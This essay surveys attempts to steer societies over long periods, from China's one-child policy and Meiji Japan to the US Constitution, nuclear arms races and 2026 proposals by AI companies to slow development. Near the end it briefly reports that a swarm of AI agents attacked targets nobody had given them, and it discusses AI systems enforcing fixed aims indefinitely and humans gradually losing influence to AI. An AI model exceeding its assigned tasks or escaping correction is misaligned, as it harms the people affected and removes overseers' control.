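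The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced how China's leadership came to want much more. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003), she argues that the policy's central ideas came from Western science, contrary to the American view that it was simply the product of a repressive communist regime. Her main figure is Song Jian, a missile scientist trained in the Soviet Union. According to UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), he had the backing of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser. Song specialised in control theory, the mathematics of steering a machine towards a target. Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how he adapted the work of the Club of Rome, a group known for computer models in which growth outruns the world's resources.

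A simplified version of his model follows each age group from one year to the next:

$$x_{a+1}(t+1) = s_a\,x_a(t), \qquad x_0(t+1) = \beta(t)\sum_a h_a\,k_a\,x_a(t)$$

Here $x_a(t)$ is the number of people aged $a$ in year $t$, and $s_a$ is the share of them who survive to their next birthday. The second equation gives the number of babies, which depends on the share of each age group who are women ($k_a$), how a woman's births are spread over her life ($h_a$), and the number of children per woman ($\beta$). Song treated $\beta$ the way an engineer guiding a missile treats its fins, as something to adjust until the calculated path ends at the target.

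Demographers use almost the same equations, which work well when $\beta$ is known. The mistake was treating $\beta$ as something the government could set. The model has no term for parents who hide a birth, pay a fine or abort a girl because they want a son.

Song's group calculated that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each. The projection assumed that fertility would stay constant, though it had just halved. According to Greenhalgh, China also had no reliable population data at the time (Marketplace, 2010). Liang Zhongtang argued against the plan at key meetings, saying that many rural families found it unthinkable to have only one child. Song, who had computers and the prestige of the missile programme, won the argument.

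Greenhalgh may give him too much credit. Provinces had begun to restrict couples to one child in late 1979, before the leadership saw most of his projections. He probably sped up the policy's adoption and made it stricter. On 25 September 1980 the Party announced the policy nationwide in an open letter to its members.

Officials enforced the one-child limit harshly. In campaigns from 1980 to 1983, they fitted women with contraceptive coils after a first birth, sterilised couples after a second and pressed women to abort a third pregnancy. Parents who broke the rules could lose 10% to 20% of their wages for up to 14 years. Rural families resisted, and from 1984 the government let some of them have a second child if the first was a girl. Local rules then varied widely, although most couples still faced a one-child limit in the 1980s and 1990s.

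### How many births did the policy prevent?

China had about 1.27 billion people in 2000, so the government missed its target by roughly 6%. It is much harder to work out how many there would have been without the policy.

Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*, built an imaginary China from other countries. A computer chose weights $w_j$ so that the weighted average of those countries matched China before each policy began, both in fertility and in such things as income, schooling and life expectancy. The estimated effect is the gap that opens up afterwards:

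$$\text{effect}(t) = F_{\text{China}}(t) - \sum_j w_j F_j(t),$$

where $F$ is the fertility rate. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, they also pretended that other countries had adopted the policies and measured the gaps there.

They found that the 1973 campaign had reduced the population by about 85 million by the end of the decade, but that the one-child policy had no statistically significant effect. The real China of 2015 had about 70 million more people than the imaginary one. They found this puzzling and attributed it to faulty statistics.

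The demographer Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, had earlier reached a very different answer, and the estimates compare as follows:

| Source | What China is compared with | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Official claim | China with its earlier, higher birth rates | 400 million fewer births |
| Goodkind | 16 countries with similar fertility in 1970 | Over 500 million fewer people today, from all the limits since 1970 |
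| Gietel-Basten and colleagues, 1973 campaign | Mainly India, Jordan and Thailand | 85 million fewer people by 1979 |
| Gietel-Basten and colleagues, one-child policy | Mainly South Korea | No significant effect |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Goodkind estimates the full effect of half a century of birth limits, while the last row covers only what the one-child rule added to the limits already in place. Goodkind says that if Gietel-Basten and colleagues had continued their first comparison past 1979, it would have implied a reduction of at least 700 million.

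He also objects to their choice of countries. They dropped more than a hundred for lack of data, and fertility in those countries averaged 4.7 children, compared with 3.6 in the ones they kept. South Korea made up three-quarters of the imaginary China after 1979, although its economy was growing exceptionally fast and it had a strong family planning programme of its own.

Goodkind argues that China's birth rate, which was flat in the 1980s, would otherwise have risen. Women who had postponed children in the 1970s were ready to have them. The government was breaking up the collective farms, whose leaders had monitored pregnancies, and farmers would now need children to support them in old age. It also relaxed the rules on late marriage, and the average age at marriage fell by three years. By his account, doctors sterilised nearly one in four Chinese women in the early 1980s, and he finds it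 hard to believe that this had no effect.

This is a plausible reason to expect some rebound, but his figure for it is close to a guess. He assumed that fertility would have rebounded from 2.8 to 4.0, which was Taiwan's level ten years after its fertility was 5.8. Few countries have ever seen a rise that large. The 85 million figure is also shaky. Gietel-Basten and colleagues found no significant effect even from the 1973 campaign when they compared China with a smaller group of countries that earlier researchers had thought similar to it.

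Goodkind asks how a policy with no significant effect on births could have had so many terrible consequences. Both can be true because a woman forced to abort one pregnancy may have a child later, so the national average hardly changes even though she suffers the full harm. The average can also stay the same while parents have fewer daughters.

A small experiment suggests that the planners could have achieved much the same result with less force. Starting in 1985, couples in Yicheng, a rural county, could have two children if they married late and spaced their births, a policy that Liang Zhongtang had persuaded the government to allow. Yicheng's population grew more slowly than the country's over the next fifteen years, and its sex ratio stayed closer to normal. However, it was only one county and was not chosen at random.

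### Sons, old age and a change of aim

Normally about 103 to 107 boys are born for every 100 girls. In China the figure rose to about 121 in 2004, as parents used ultrasound to identify girls and then aborted them. It was still 111.5 in 2025, according to health authority figures that Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, reported in August 2026. The one-child policy contributed by giving parents who wanted a son fewer chances to have one, but it wasn't the only cause, because South Korea and parts of India also had far too few girls without any such rule.

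The ageing of China's population followed directly from Song's equations. If every couple has one child, each generation is about half the size of the one before, and a young worker may have two parents and four grandparents to help support. At the end of 2025, people aged 65 and over made up 15.9% of the population, and those aged 15 and under made up 16.4%. South Korea and Japan have aged without such a policy, so China would have aged anyway, though perhaps later.

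Neither problem was a surprise, since the open letter of 1980 acknowledged that people were worried about an ageing population, a shortage of workers and an excess of men. It said that ageing would not appear for at least forty years, and that the country could adopt a different policy in about thirty. Both forecasts were roughly right. The letter did not address the harder question of whether people would start having more children when the government wanted them to.

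In 2013, the Chinese government let couples have two children if either parent was an only child. It announced a two-child limit for everyone in 2015 and raised it to three in 2021. *The effect of gradually lifting the two-child policy on demographic changes* finds that the relaxation added an average of 1.16 births per thousand people between 2011 and 2020, or about 1.6 million a year, though the effect shrank over time. This increase suggests the limits had still been preventing some births. Yet Basten and Jiang (2015), in *Fertility in China*, had correctly warned before the two-child announcement that there was little pent-up demand for children. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* reports that neither looser limits nor "baby bonuses" has done much to raise fertility.

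Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) gives the number of births each year:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.62 million | 9.56 million | 9.02 million | 9.54 million | 7.92 million |

In 2025, deaths in China outnumbered births by 3.39 million. AFP's *China's birth rate falls to lowest on record* (2026) reports that the birth rate was the lowest since records began in 1949, even though the government had begun to pay childcare subsidies. In January 2026, the government also started to tax condoms.

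China's birth rate continued to fall after the government began trying to increase it, so this case fails one of the tests for control. That test is a little unfair here, because a subsidy is a much weaker tool than forced sterilisation. But it is hard to force people to raise children, so the government's power over births was mainly a power to reduce them.

### Meiji Japan

The men who took power in Japan in 1868 also set out to remake their society, and they came much closer to getting what they wanted. Ten years earlier, foreign powers had pressed Japan into treaties that let foreign consuls try their own citizens accused of crimes in Japan and took away Japan's right to set its import duties. In 1868 samurai from a few western domains overthrew the shogun, the military ruler, in the name of the young emperor Meiji. They wanted a "rich country, strong army" and an end to the treaties.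 In April the emperor promised in the Charter Oath to seek knowledge throughout the world.

In December 1871 the Japanese government sent the nobleman Iwakura Tomomi to America and Europe with several of its most powerful ministers and about a hundred officials, students and attendants. They hoped to start renegotiating Japan's treaties with Western powers, but the attempt failed in Washington within months. They spent the rest of the trip, which lasted nearly two years, visiting factories, schools, prisons and parliaments. Kume Kunitake, who wrote the official account, concluded that most of Europe's industrial wealth was only about forty years old, so Japan might be able to catch up.

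Japan's leaders borrowed from whichever country seemed best at something, and changed models when one disappointed them:

| | First attempt | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Army** | French instructors | A German adviser from 1885, after Germany had defeated France |
| **Schools** | A centralised plan on French lines, 1872 | Looser American-style rules in 1879, then tighter control and a system with Prussian features in 1886 |
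| **Banks** | National banks on American lines, 1872 | A central bank on the Belgian model, 1882 |
| **Silk** | A state mill with French machinery, 1872 | Private mills with cheaper machines made partly of wood; the state sold its mill in 1893 |

The government took three attempts to set up a banking system. The law of 1872 required banks to exchange their notes for gold, and only four opened. The government dropped the requirement in 1876, and more than 150 banks were soon issuing notes. The government also printed money to pay for a war against rebel samurai, and prices soared. The finance minister, Matsukata Masayoshi, then withdrew much of the paper money and founded the Bank of Japan. His cuts ended the inflation but pushed the price of rice down so far that many farmers lost their land.

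These leaders could correct their mistakes because most of the results appeared within a few years, while many of the same men were still in charge. They could also compare their work with foreign examples, and they had no single theory to defend. Hayek's problem was smaller too, since private businessmen made most decisions about what to produce, especially after the government sold many of its factories in the 1880s.

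By most measures Japan's plan worked. Official school enrolment rose from 28% of children in 1873 to about 98% by 1910, though not all of them attended regularly. Angus Maddison estimates that output per person grew by 88% between 1870 and 1913, or about 1.5% a year, but it was still little more than a quarter of Britain's. In 1899 foreign consuls lost their power to try cases in Japan, and in 1911 Japan regained full control of its import duties.

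Some of this would have happened anyway. Perhaps 40% of boys were already getting some schooling before 1868, and the shogun's government had started to build a modern shipyard with French help. Japan was also lucky that a silkworm disease in Europe created a large market for its silk in the 1860s, just as the country opened to trade. But China had skilled officials and built foreign-style arsenals and shipyards in the same decades, and it lost a war to Japan in 1895. The choices Japan's leaders made explain a good deal of the difference.

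### Does the later militarism count against the plan?

Judged by its results up to 1911, Meiji Japan was one of the great successes of deliberate planning, but the country later lost the independence that the Meiji leaders had worked to secure. In 1931 army officers seized Manchuria without their government's approval. Japan invaded the rest of China in 1937 and attacked the United States in 1941. By 1945 about three million Japanese were dead, along with many millions of people in the countries Japan had invaded. American-led forces then occupied Japan until 1952.

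One defence of the plan is that its makers can't be held responsible for everything that happened sixty years later. Elected parties led most of Japan's governments in the 1920s, and they might have kept control of the army without the world depression. The Meiji leaders could also be cautious. When Iwakura and his colleagues returned in 1873, they stopped a plan to invade Korea because Japan wasn't ready.

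The case against the plan is stronger. A "strong army" was half of the slogan, and the same generation of leaders took Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. They also created the weakness that the officers later exploited. In 1878 they made the army's general staff independent of the civilian government, partly to keep party politics out of the army, and the constitution of 1889 gave supreme command to the emperor. In practice the emperor seldom gave orders, and a handful of elder statesmen settled disputes between generals and ministers in private. This worked while they lived, but Yamagata Aritomo, the most powerful of them in military matters, died in 1922, and nobody inherited his authority over the army.

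The Meiji leaders controlled a great deal for about forty years, and what came next doesn't negate their success. But the state they built depended on them personally to keep it on course.

### The United States Constitution

The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 thought harder about their successors. They assumed that ambitious people would hold office, and tried to make officials restrain one another. Few political designs have lasted as long as theirs. Congress, the presidency and the Supreme Court still exist, and the country has held its federal elections on schedule ever since, even during the Civil War.

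The method of choosing a president, however, broke down almost at once. Each state was to appoint electors, who would each vote for two people. Whoever came first would be president if he had a majority, and the runner-up would be vice president. If nobody had a majority, Congress would choose. Alexander Hamilton expected the electors to be well-informed men who would deliberate on the candidates' merits. George Mason, another delegate, predicted that they would scatter their votes so widely that Congress would choose the president nineteen times out of twenty.

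Both men imagined a country without national parties. James Madison had argued that the republic was too large for a majority to combine around a single interest, yet within a few years he was helping Thomas Jefferson to organise a party. In 1796 the system made John Adams president and his opponent, Jefferson, vice president. In 1800 all 73 Republican electors gave one vote to Jefferson and one to his running mate, Aaron Burr, which inevitably produced a tie. The House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose Jefferson.

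The Twelfth Amendment solved that problem in 1804 by having electors vote separately for president and vice president. But nobody restored the deliberation Hamilton had expected of electors, who became party loyalists and cast the votes expected of them. Congress has chosen a president only twice, in 1801 and 1825.

The designers did not foresee the parties, but they had provided a way to correct mistakes. Slavery was a different kind of failure, because they knew about it and accepted it to keep the southern states in the union. Constitutional procedures could not resolve the conflict over slavery, and the Civil War killed at least 620,000 soldiers before the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it in 1865.

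The electoral college survived by serving a different purpose from the one its designers intended. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen calls this "conversion". People with new aims often find it easier to take over an existing institution than to build one. The delegates to the Constitutional Convention were thinking largely of trade barriers when they gave Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. In 1964 Congress used that power to forbid hotels and restaurants from turning away Black customers, and the Supreme Court upheld the law.

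The effect of an institution can also change while its rules stay the same, as the world around it changes. Every US state has always had two senators. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, whereas California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming. Lawmakers who wrote a rule may therefore have little control over what it does two centuries later.

### How long designs last

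Most constitutions don't last long enough to guide a society over the long term. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied nearly every national constitution written since 1789. Half lasted no more than about 19 years, and only about a fifth reached the age of 50. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were detailed, easy to amend and written with many groups taking part. The American constitution has lasted even though it is short, very hard to amend and was written by 55 men from the upper ranks of society, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens.

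If every constitution had the same constant risk of ending, a median life of 19 years would mean a risk of about 3.6% a year. The chance of lasting from 1789 to 2026 would then be

$$0.5^{237/19} \approx 0.00018,$$

or about 1 in 5,700. There have been only about a thousand national constitutions, most of them much more recent, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the American one. Some designs or some countries must carry a much lower risk.

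Several philosophers and AI researchers think that future plans for a society could last far longer than past ones. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, to make commitments that bind indefinitely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have described how this might work. Human rulers die, and their successors want other things or interpret the old rules differently. An AI system could keep an exact record of its founders' aims, store copies in many places, check them against each other and enforce those aims without ageing. If the system had no rivals, little on Earth could remove it.

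To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a design would need an annual risk of failure no higher than about one in 1.4 million, some 50,000 times lower than the figure for constitutions. Supporters can fairly reply that the historical rate doesn't apply, because it comes from institutions run by mortal people. But that leaves them with no track record, only an argument about machines that nobody has built.

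The philosopher David Thorstad doubts more generally that people can often make a predictable difference to the very distant future, since the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to foresee. An exact record also doesn't remove the problem of interpretation. The American delegates' words have survived intact, but judges still disagree about how they apply to things the delegates never imagined. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that an AI system could preserve the founders' way of thinking and use it to rule on new cases. That might keep the interpretation consistent, but the founders' plans would still be subject to whatever they had failed to anticipate. All of this would also first require someone to give an AI system exactly the aims they intended.

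MacAskill opposes settling the course of the future now. He suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set time, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. He cites Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under explicitly temporary agreements. He also cites a letter in which Jefferson told Madison that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Jefferson had taken the number from mortality tables, as the time it would take for half of the adults alive at any moment to die. Coincidentally, the median constitution also lasts about 19 years.

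Madison replied in 1790 that laws with a fixed end would make property insecure and set off a struggle each time one came up for renewal. He added that later generations can fairly inherit some obligations because they benefit from what earlier ones build. Expiry dates don't guarantee that anyone will reconsider a law. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 of the new surveillance powers to lapse after four years. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

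## When rivals foresee a danger and create it anyway

Song Jian and the Meiji leaders each tried to steer one country. When several governments or companies compete, they may all foresee a bad result and still cause it, because none can prevent it by holding back alone.

### A race with two players

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to race to build a dangerous technology or hold back. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

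| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's best reply whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each. Neither has made a mistake. Both can read the whole table, and a cleverer player would race too. (Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.)

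Rivals who face each other again and again have more to lose. Let $\delta$ be how much a player values the next round compared with the present one, and suppose that each holds back until the other races, then races for ever. Holding back earns 3 in every round. Racing earns 4 now and 2 in every later round. Restraint pays at least as well when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

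The value of $\delta$ depends partly on patience and partly on whether there will be another round. A player who expects this round's winner to settle everything has little reason to hold back.

The calculation also assumes that each player sees a breach straight away. If a breach stays hidden for $k$ rounds, the cheat collects 4 each round, and the condition becomes $\delta^k \ge \frac{1}{2}$. For five rounds, this means players must value the next round at 87% or more of the present one. Inspectors who find breaches quickly can therefore make restraint possible between rivals who don't like or trust each other.

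Other kinds of knowledge can make a race worse. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams move faster if they skimp on safety, and they take more risks when they know one another's capabilities.

Even patient players who see everything may race, because racing is the best reply to a rival who is certain to race. The payoffs are also an assumption. If racing alone were dangerous for the racer too, lowering the payoff from 4 to 2.5, the best reply to a rival who held back would be to hold back. The two would then only have to trust each other to avoid a race. People who disagree about a real race often disagree about which of these payoff tables describes it.

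### Szilard tries to keep a secret

MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a case study by Katja Grace. She wanted to check a popular story that the physicist Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons years in advance and successfully acted to reduce the danger.

The first half of the story is true. In September 1933, Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Germany for London that year, read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. He realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever one neutron hit it, each reaction could set off two more. Eighty doublings could take about a millionth of a second, and by then about $10^{24}$ atoms would have reacted, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. He didn't know which element, if any, would work.

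Leo Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked the historian how a patent was supposed to help, since patents normally make ideas public. Grace concludes in her study that Szilard's purpose is unclear. He may have wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but the patent did neither. Szilard's ignorance of uranium was lucky. According to Physics World, he was later glad that he hadn't begun his search for a working chain reaction in Britain, because Germany might then have built the bomb first.

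In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, split the uranium atom. Szilard, now in New York, saw that a chain reaction would be possible only if the splitting released more neutrons. He asked the physicists who could find out to keep their results to themselves. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn measured about two neutrons for each atom split. Enrico Fermi, who thought a bomb was a remote possibility, reluctantly agreed to hold back his own paper.

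Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to join Szilard's plan because they believed in open publication and wanted to be first. They reported the neutrons in March and estimated how many there were in a second paper on 22 April. Two days later, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German army about a possible explosive. Szilard's plan failed because it needed every capable laboratory to stay silent.

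Secrecy worked better later. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish their measurements of graphite, which a reactor can use to slow neutrons. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that contained impurities and concluded that it wouldn't work, so the Germans relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. The Nuclear Museum credits Szilard with helping to identify boron as the harmful impurity and working with suppliers to deal with it. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

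### The letter to Roosevelt

After Szilard failed to stop the race, he helped his side win it. He persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, warning that Germany might build a bomb and asking for government help with a large chain-reaction experiment. Roosevelt approved the money, and the experiment succeeded in Chicago on 2 December 1942 with a uranium lattice that Szilard had designed.

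Physics World writes that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Grace, however, found that the letter led to a government committee but not to the later acceleration of the work. A 1941 British report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible within a few years, probably mattered more.

Szilard's choice fits the table. If Germany was racing, a country that held back would get the worst payoff. But Germany was hardly racing. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time for the war, and had cut back its support. American intelligence officers learned this only in late 1944, from captured papers in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, then left the Manhattan Project because its original purpose had gone. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and the project continued.

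### A forecast that changed nothing

In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, including Szilard, sent the US government the Franck Report, named after their chairman, James Franck. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead by secrecy or by buying up uranium, because the basic science was widely known. Other nations might need only three or four years to close the existing gap. The scientists warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make it harder to win support for international control, so they proposed first demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island.

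A panel of four leading physicists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they knew of no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard then organised a petition to the president. According to the Nuclear Museum, many scientists at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee were willing to sign. The military stopped the petition there, saying it would reveal that a usable bomb existed. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, as the Franck Report had warned.

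The scientists correctly predicted the arms race, but the demonstration they proposed might not have prevented it. Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one.

The main attempt at an agreement came in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for bombs. It would inspect all other atomic activity, and no great power could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries destroy their bombs first and arrange controls afterwards.

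So each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union was also unwilling to let foreigners inspect its territory, and without inspection neither side could have detected a breach in time. The arms race continued during the talks, and the Americans exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan was never carried out.

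When rivals distrust each other, one side's restraint may fail to persuade the other to hold back. In 1949 Oppenheimer and other advisers urged the United States not to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, but President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness.

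### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, rather than the dozens this pattern might lead us to expect. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 1975 there were six, plus India, which had tested a device the year before.

Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The five members that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and let international inspectors check their nuclear material, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

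The inspectors shorten the time that a breach stays hidden, which is what the race model requires. They haven't always succeeded. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a treaty member in good standing, had been running a large secret weapons programme. Governments responded in 1997 with a stricter agreement that lets inspectors visit places a country has not declared, although countries don't have to sign it. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

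It is uncertain how much of the restraint was due to the treaty. Kennedy was describing what might happen if his efforts failed, so the difference between his figures and the real ones doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. West Germany and Japan had an American promise of protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work, and could threaten to withdraw its support. Other countries had their own reasons for restraint. South Africa, for example, dismantled its six bombs as apartheid was ending.

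Still, the treaty and American pressure together changed the incentives for a country such as South Korea. Racing to build a bomb now meant losing an ally, and inspectors could check whether a neighbour was keeping its promise of restraint. Governments chose both policies to limit the spread of the bomb, and the result was close to what they wanted.

The nuclear powers have restrained themselves less. Their combined stocks fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but mostly after the end of the Cold War had removed much of the reason for the arms race. In 2019 the physicist Zia Mian described a turn from restraint back towards preparing to fight nuclear wars, which he thought exposed contradictions in arms control itself. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

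### Control or luck?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though that may not be a result of good control. The documented near misses leave room for argument:

- **January 1961.** An American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.
- **October 1962.** During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosives to force a Soviet submarine to surface. By one officer's account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Some other Soviet submariners doubted the story.
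- **November 1979.** American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed training data into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles.
- **September 1983.** A Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would be much larger and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had confused the satellites.

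The 1979 alarm is the best evidence for control because people had built independent sensors and the officers used them as intended. Petrov's case is much weaker evidence, since another officer might have passed the warning on. Superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order an attack, so passing it on would not necessarily have led to war.

The years of peace tell us less than one might hope. Compounding different yearly risks of nuclear use gives the chance of getting through 81 years without it:

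| Yearly chance | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 81 years without use | 92% | 44% | 8% | 2% |

A steady 5% yearly risk of nuclear use is hard to reconcile with the historical record, but we can't tell from the record whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%. Over the next century, a 1% yearly risk would make nuclear use more likely than not, while a 0.1% risk would mean only about a 10% chance.

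Leaders learned from some of the scares. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and engineers made it much harder for a bomb to go off by accident. People therefore had some control over nuclear weapons, but they also needed luck, and nobody can say how much.

### Does competition set the course?

Some writers see the arms race as one example of a much wider pattern, in which competition determines what happens to a society and people's intentions make little difference. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, named after the god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice their children, makes this case. One of its examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out the profits. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone installs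 one, each farm makes $700. But an owner who switches his filter off makes $999, while the others drop to $699. The other owners have the same incentive to stop filtering, and eventually they all do and the profits disappear.

Alexander generalises this to any hard enough competition. Someone can gain an advantage by giving up something people value, and others must do the same or lose. In the end everyone has given it up and the competition is as hard as before. The spread of farming in Europe looked something like this, since farmers outnumbered the people who preferred to forage.

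The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to the very long run. His 2009 post *This Is the Dream Time* argued that people today are rich enough to live by ideals and habits that do little for their survival. He expected competition among their descendants to remove those habits and push incomes back towards subsistence. More recently, he has worried that cultures facing too little competition may wander into habits that harm them, such as having very few children. He calls this cultural drift, and as in his earlier account, no one chooses where a society goes.

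In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to AI in the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They note that governments and companies have served people fairly well partly because they needed them. A state that lives off taxes on wages wants its workers healthy and educated, and a ruler whose soldiers may refuse to shoot has to be careful. If machines come to do the work and the fighting, that reason for looking after people disappears. Each company would replace its staff because its competitors were doing so, and each government would allow it for fear of falling behind other countries. People could lose most of their influence without any AI system trying to take it.

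Oil states are a partial comparison. Rulers who can live off oil money depend less on their citizens, and many have ignored their citizens' wishes. Norway is a counterexample, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and its citizens still work, vote and pay taxes.

One objection to all these arguments is that people often escape such traps. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In 1517, the Swiss village of Törbel wrote down a rule that no one could send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than he could feed over the winter. An official counted the cows and could fine offenders. The rule still existed when an anthropologist studied the village more than four centuries later. Villagers could spot a breach quickly because they saw one another's cows, and they cared about the future because they expected to be neighbours for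 life. Ostrom also described fisheries and irrigation schemes where cooperation broke down.

Larger groups have managed to coordinate too, as governments did when they agreed to restrict ozone-destroying chemicals. Alexander himself lists coordination as one of four things that hold the process back. The other three are spare resources, physical limits and competitors' frequent need to please people in order to win, and he worries that new technology will weaken them.

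The thesis also risks being unfalsifiable, because its supporters can blame competition when rivals race and credit favourable incentives when they cooperate. To be testable, it has to predict when restraint will fail. The race model predicts that restraint will fail when breaches are hard to see, when winning once settles everything, or when there are too many players to watch. Breaches were hard to see in the nuclear diplomacy of 1946, while none of the three conditions held in the village of Törbel.

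Another objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that machines that do what people want could also help them negotiate, check agreements and notice that they were losing influence. But people would have to use the machines this way early, while governments still needed their votes and labour. Nobody can test this against a past case, because people have never faced a competitor that could do nearly all their work.

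### AI developers ask to slow down

People in charge of the AI race have warned about it. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who heads the leading AI company Anthropic, called the enormous sums at stake in AI a "trap", Quartz reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei still committed his company to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

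By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. AI systems had started to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had given them. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies.

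Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that letting outsiders watch does not itself slow development, and that slowing down always depends on others in his plan.

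That is a fair description, but the race model also suggests the first step. Satellites could count missile silos for the arms treaties of the 1970s, but nobody can tell from outside a data centre what its computers are training. Companies that promised to hold back couldn't check on one another without someone inside.

Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. It exists to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less or more slowly, which is close to what Amodei wants them to do. He asked for government help with this. By November, the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were advising companies on how to reduce their legal risk, in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

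His competitors quickly agreed in principle. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk said Amodei was right. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Nine days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards. It also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

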